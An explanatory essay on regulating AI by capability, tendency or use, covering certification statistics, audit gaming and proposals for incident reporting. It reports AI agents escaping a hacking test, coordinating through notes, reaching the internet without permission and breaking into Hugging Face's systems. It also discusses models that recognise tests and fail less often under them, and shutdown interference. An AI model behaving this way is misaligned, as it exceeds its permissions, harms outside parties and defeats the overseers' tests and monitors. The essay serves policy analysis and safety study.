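If 40 new models a year can all break into a company's network, a regulator can't tell from their capability scores which ones are safer. One proposal is to measure how each model tends to behave and restrict those that misbehave too often. Another is to regulate what people do with the models and the harm that results, rather than the models themselves. Both would give capability a smaller role, but regulators can apply a rule about tendency before a model is released, whereas they mostly can't apply a rule about use until someone has acted.

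### What separates equally capable models

Suppose two agents can both take over a network, and each does 10,000 jobs a day. In one job out of 100, the first agent attacks a target that nobody chose. The second does this in one job out of a million. A rule based only on capability would treat them alike, even though the first would make 100 unwanted attacks a day and the second about one every 100 days.

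*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes that regulators require pre-release tests of an agent's "agency", roughly how independently it pursues goals. Regulators would identify the level at which misalignment appears and set limits for each industry. A hospital's agent might then have to be less independent than one that books holidays. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes statistical certification, arguing that laws such as the EU AI Act require risk to be acceptable but don't define it in measurable terms.

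deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, works out such a scheme in detail. A company would freeze one version of its product, declare what mix of jobs it will do, and have an auditor certify that it fails less often than a set limit. The certificate would state a confidence level and expire on a fixed date. It would describe a product in a particular use, so nobody would have to determine a model's one "true" tendency.

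OpenAI has applied similar reasoning to itself. In July 2026 several of its models, mainly an internal research model, escaped a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the company was keeping its largest planned training run on hold until it had more evidence of alignment. By then OpenAI already knew what its models could do and needed to know how they would behave.

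### No failures in 10,000 tests

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 independent tests and the model never fails. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)<sup>10,000</sup>, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.0003. The developer can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate above about 3 in 10,000, but can't rule out lower ones. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because after *n* tests without a failure the upper limit is about 3/*n*.

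If people send the model 100 million similar requests a day, a rate of 3 in 10,000 means 30,000 failures a day. The true number might be zero, but the tests can't show that. To lower the limit to one failure a day, the developer would need about 300 million clean tests, as many requests as the model receives in three days.

Rules about common failures need far fewer tests than rules about rare ones. For example, 59 tests without a failure are enough to rule out a failure rate above 5%. Testing can therefore support a cap on how often an office assistant deletes files without permission, but not a claim that an agent will almost never attack a hospital.

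The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble the requests. OpenAI's hacking test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had solved before the July incident. Agents stuck on their tasks left messages for each other in a shared software service, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among those 198. A developer who had tested the same models on 10,000 solvable tasks might have seen nothing wrong.

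### Passing the test and failing at work

After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised the surrounding computer systems during the hacking test. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. The public product could therefore meet a cap on this rate while the same model exceeded it in the laboratory, where the break-in began.

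Ordinary software can also do much worse in use than in testing. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a tool from the company Epic that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool seemed highly accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors a flood of false alarms.

A company that chooses the test conditions can exploit such differences. For example, the maker of the office assistant that deletes more files when deadlines are tight could report a rate of 2.5% instead of 15.5% by understating how many of its customers' jobs have tight deadlines. deVadoss simulated companies that could distort their declarations in this way. Among products whose true failure rate was above the limit, the share that got a certificate rose from 0.2% to 46%.

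His remedy is to compare the declared mix of jobs with the real one and charge the company for the squared differences. A high enough charge brought the share back to about 0.2%. The charge can't make companies perfectly honest, because halving a small exaggeration cuts the charge to a quarter but the benefit only to about half, so a company always gains from exaggerating slightly. The remedy also works only if someone outside the company can see what customers use the product for.

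A model that recognises tests also distorts the result. In another of deVadoss's calculations, an auditor runs 400 tests and allows up to 11 failures, to show that the failure rate is below 5%. A product that fails 6% of the time would pass 0.2% of these audits. If it recognised every test and failed 60% less often in tests than in use, it would pass 74% of them.

Even an honest low score can have more than one explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues consider a model that rarely interferes with its own shutdown. It might have little tendency to preserve itself, or it might only have learned not to interfere with procedures that people have set up. These explanations predict different behavior when the threat to the model isn't a shutdown procedure, and a regulator with only the score couldn't tell which was right.

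If a company needs a certain score to release its product, it has a strong reason to raise that score by any means available. Anthropic's experiments showed that training on material close to a test can improve the result without improving behaviour elsewhere. A company that fails can also make a small change and try again. In deVadoss's simulations of 24 certification rounds, about 30% of versions had a failure rate exactly at the limit and so should not have passed. When the standard stayed the same, at least one of these versions passed in 23% of the simulations. Tightening the standard every round cut this to 1%, but then only 21% of the acceptable versions passed.

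To keep models from recognizing when they are being tested, deVadoss proposes a sealed audit. The auditor picks a random sample of real requests in advance and publishes the selection in encrypted form, so that neither the model nor the company can tell which requests are in the sample. Independent reviewers then mark the sampled answers, and the auditor reveals the selection. The design is clever, but deVadoss tested it only by calculation, not on a real AI system. The audit also can't start until the system is released, so any failure the reviewers find has already happened to a customer.

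None of this helps much with open-weight models. A developer can measure the tendencies of the version it publishes, but users can retrain their copies the next day.

### Regulating the act

In *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, Stoica (2026), a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues that the law should treat AI as it treats people, by holding a system to account for what it actually does. Stoica also argues that no test before release can cover every task, tool and setting. For example, an agent might later use a tool that didn't exist when testers certified the agent.

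Others held this view before him. Willison (2024) quotes the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, who wanted to regulate high-risk uses in areas like healthcare and criminal justice rather than model development. Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, points out that the law punishes people who attack someone with a hammer but doesn't specially regulate making hammers. Laws against fraud and discrimination also apply whatever tool the offender used.

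The American ban on fake product reviews shows how such a rule works. *Why the DEFIANCE Act and FTC Ban on Fake Product Reviews*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, praises the regulator for not pursuing the makers of the models used to write fake reviews. A model can hardly distinguish a real customer who wants help with a review from a spammer who has never bought the product, but an investigator often can by comparing the reviews with the sales records. The investigator doesn't have to show what any model tends to do, and real customers can go on using AI to write reviews.

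*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) argues, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, that tests of a model alone are a poor guide to the harm it will do. The paper criticises a vetoed California bill that would have required developers to assess, before releasing a model, whether it was reasonably capable of causing critical harm.

Some of these writers have money at stake, though their arguments still deserve an answer. Perault wrote for a16z, which invests in AI startups. Stoica co-founded Databricks, which sells AI software, and Arena, which ranks AI models and could benefit from a rule requiring continuous assessment.

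Stoica's comparison with prison is weak, because a safety test is much more like a medical licence than a jail sentence. He partly accepts this, since he would keep pre-release tests as a baseline. The comparison is also weak because a dangerous person is in one place at a time and usually fears punishment, whereas a company can run thousands of copies of a dangerous model and the law can deter only the people behind it.

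### Preparing for models that everyone has

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reach a similar conclusion for different reasons in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They object that limits on releasing models burden the companies that make tools, not the criminals who misuse them. Such limits also delay misuse only briefly, since open-weight models soon catch up. Nuclear controls have worked partly because weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but AI has no equivalent.

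They would spend the effort on resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. For cyberattacks, this includes paying people who report security flaws and testing the systems of schools and hospitals. For biological attacks, it includes screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. These defences help whether or not the attacker used AI. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) made an earlier case for them. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan called resilience the most neglected defence and said it must become central. They expect highly capable models to stay widely available.

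The best evidence for resilience comes from computer security. Free automated tools that find software flaws far faster than people can have been available for years, and defenders have gained a great deal from them. But the Knight First Amendment Institute essay also describes a period when such attacks were new to the internet and 15-year-olds could bring down leading online shops. Society recovered from that, but a comparable period with engineered pathogens could kill a great many people before defences caught up.

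Resilience also depends on knowing what to prepare for. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that evaluating models before release could give defenders more time, so capability tests are useful to their approach even though it doesn't rely on restricting models. They acknowledge that the main obstacle is getting many agencies to cooperate, which the US government has been poor at.

### When the bill comes too late

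Use-based rules rely heavily on penalties and damages, but a company can pay no more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $2 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion in harm. The harm averages $1 billion a year, but the company's own loss averages only $20 million. The company would therefore lose money by spending $50 million a year on a precaution that removed the danger, even though the precaution would prevent far more harm than that.

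Victims also have to find out who harmed them. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face went to the police about its break-in before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. It found out because OpenAI traced the activity and told the company, which a criminal running an open-weight model on a rented computer would not have done.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) shows that organisations argue about fault even when their duty is simply to achieve a result. A tax authority whose AI profiled people unlawfully argued that it hadn't broken data protection law, because no human had decided to discriminate and the model was merely poorly understood. Data protection authorities reject this defence because they consider deciding to use the AI to be itself a decision about how to handle people's data. The UK's financial regulator had suggested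 it would take a similar position, but a 2026 review left the matter to future reform of liability law.

The most serious limit is that a court can make a company replace stolen money but can't undo harms like deaths in a pandemic. Liability helps with such harms only if the fear of it changes what companies do beforehand, and the example of the $2 billion company shows how weak that fear can be.

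### Getting a signal before the damage

Supporters of use-based rules can answer that a law could require companies to insure against the damage they might do, which would increase the money available for compensation. An insurer would have to set its premium before anything had gone wrong, so it would probably ask for the same tests of capability and tendency that a regulator would. But insurers can also run out of money, and the damage from a pandemic would exceed what any of them could pay.

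Incident reporting lets officials act on small failures before large ones happen. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that without it, regulators can't know what they are missing. But what must be reported depends heavily on how the rules define an incident. The Act defines a serious incident for AI systems but not for the models inside them, a gap that the Code of Practice partly fills. Booth reports that no US law compelled OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face break-in. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI told him that under the state laws "only the most grievous incidents will actually be reported."

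Counting incidents can also push companies towards the wrong remedy. In one of deVadoss's simulations, an AI system starts to fail in 20% of tasks, while the backup, such as a human worker, fails in 1%. Switching to the backup reduces failures. But if each failure costs $100, the switch saves $19 a task on average, so it wastes money if the backup costs more than that. A regulator who sees only the incident count would still call the switch an improvement.

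Monitoring can catch misconduct while it is happening. OpenAI had software that scanned its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but didn't run it on the tests that led to the break-in. The company later ran it on the records and found that it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems. Such monitoring has to cover internal tests as well as released products.

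Regulators could also penalise companies for near misses, which would punish dangerous carelessness even when luck prevents harm. Companies might then hide their near misses. Stoica would protect companies that monitor in good faith, disclose incidents and fix them quickly. Regulators could do both if they penalised concealment most heavily.

A near miss is much more useful if someone finds out why it happened. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to search training records to see how often the model had done something similar, and ideally to retrain it without parts of the data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. Such an investigation would use one instance of conduct to gather evidence about the model's tendencies.

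### Four ways to cause harm

The best basis for a rule depends on how the harm would happen. If a criminal might download an open-weight model and use it to attack a water company, the earliest usable signal is a capability test before publication, in which testers also retrain the model to remove its refusals. The published version's refusal rate would mislead officials because users can cheaply remove such safeguards, as *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* notes. Evidence of conduct comes last, because the developer has no record of what people do with their copies.

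If the criminal uses a hosted service instead, a capability test can show which kinds of request to watch for, but it can't distinguish the criminal from thousands of other customers using the same model. The first sign that can is the customer's conduct. For example, one account might ask about a water company's staff, email system and backups in a single evening, and the host could close it before the attack. A capability score for the model without its filters would overstate the service's danger, while an average refusal rate would understate it, because a determined user can keep asking.

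A system can cause harm even when nobody misuses it and it does what it is told. For example, a charity might tell an agent to delete the records of donors who have given nothing for a year. The agent complies, and the charity loses the records of people who give every second Christmas. The earliest warning would come from a tendency test, run on copies of the charity's data, that measures how often the agent checks before carrying out an unclear order that it can't undo. A dangerous-capability test wouldn't help, because deleting records takes almost no skill. A disobedience test would be misleading, because the agent would get a perfect score.

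The Hugging Face break-in is an example of agents doing harm that nobody asked for. OpenAI's timeline begins on 12 May, when an agent in training left a note asking others for a missing file. On 26 May an agent got onto the internet without permission. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in July didn't know how significant it was. The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, and OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July.

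A rule triggered by harm to outsiders would not have applied until July. The small violations in May, more than six weeks earlier, were also conduct, but they mattered as evidence of a tendency to work around restrictions. A capability test could have shown that this model needed watching, but not what it would do. Tests under the public product's conditions might have been falsely reassuring. So might a handful of transcripts, because some agents read the messages and refused to join in.

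| Case | Earliest usable signal | Misleading evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse of an open-weight model | Capability, tested before publication and after retraining | Refusal rate of the published version |
| Misuse of a hosted service | Users' conduct, visible in their requests | Capability without filters; average refusal rate |
| Accident by an obedient agent | Tendency to check unclear orders, tested on similar work | Dangerous-capability scores; tests for disobedience |
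| Harmful action nobody asked for | Tendency, inferred from small violations in training and testing | Clean results from the public product; no harm so far |

### Proposals that combine the bases

OpenAI's new internal policy combines capability, conduct and tendency. It covers models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The company must monitor these models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or evaluation. If the monitor raises a severe alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Later training depends partly on evidence of alignment. OpenAI reports significant cost and delay to its research, and only OpenAI enforces the policy.

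A bill in the US Congress would make some such duties law. According to *The Hugging Face Incident*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would require developers to publish safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe), report critical incidents, and undergo audits. A safety case can draw on evidence of both capability and tendency, and an incident report can show that the argument was wrong. Auditors would need enough skill and access to challenge the developer's account, and few people outside the leading companies have either.

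Stoica's "AI Safety Management System" would supplement tests before release with continuous, independent assessment of real behaviour. Systems with more autonomy and reach would carry heavier duties. Assessors would need to see how people use a product, which raises privacy concerns for customers. He would also limit regulation to conduct that would be illegal for a human. An agent's note on its own developer's server is probably legal, so this limit might exclude the most useful early warning in the OpenAI case.

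Another approach is to regulate the company. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a proposal to regulate large AI developers much as American regulators supervise banks and insurers, because rules for models and rules for uses may both miss the most distinctive risks of advanced AI. An inspector could ask why a warning still hadn't reached the people responsible two months later, a failure that no test of a model would reveal. The rule would not cover small developers or people who retrain downloaded models, and the proposal is not meant to be the only form of regulation.

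*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (2026) proposes building resilience and overseeing complete systems, developers, agents and cloud providers as well as models, because tests of the model alone become less informative as more of its abilities come from the software and computing power around it. One regulator could then catch what another missed, but companies might face overlapping demands, and each regulator might assume that another was watching.

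deVadoss would attach legal consequences to his certificates. A company that kept running a product after its certificate expired, or after an alarm, would have broken a specific duty, so a victim wouldn't have to prove that it had been unreasonable. App stores, cloud providers, payment companies and insurers could refuse to serve products without a valid certificate. This would make private companies into enforcers, and deVadoss acknowledges that he hasn't worked out who would supervise them.

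The testing could also be expensive. Suppose a clinic's chatbot gives wrong answers to 2% of patients in general, but to 15% of those who speak a minority language, who make up 1% of all patients. An audit of 400 random conversations with a 5% limit would pass the chatbot about 85% of the time. To certify it for the minority-language group too, the auditor would need about 312 conversations from that group, which means sampling about 31,200 at random. If the auditor could select the group's conversations directly, 312 would be enough, but someone would have to decide before the audit which groups to protect.
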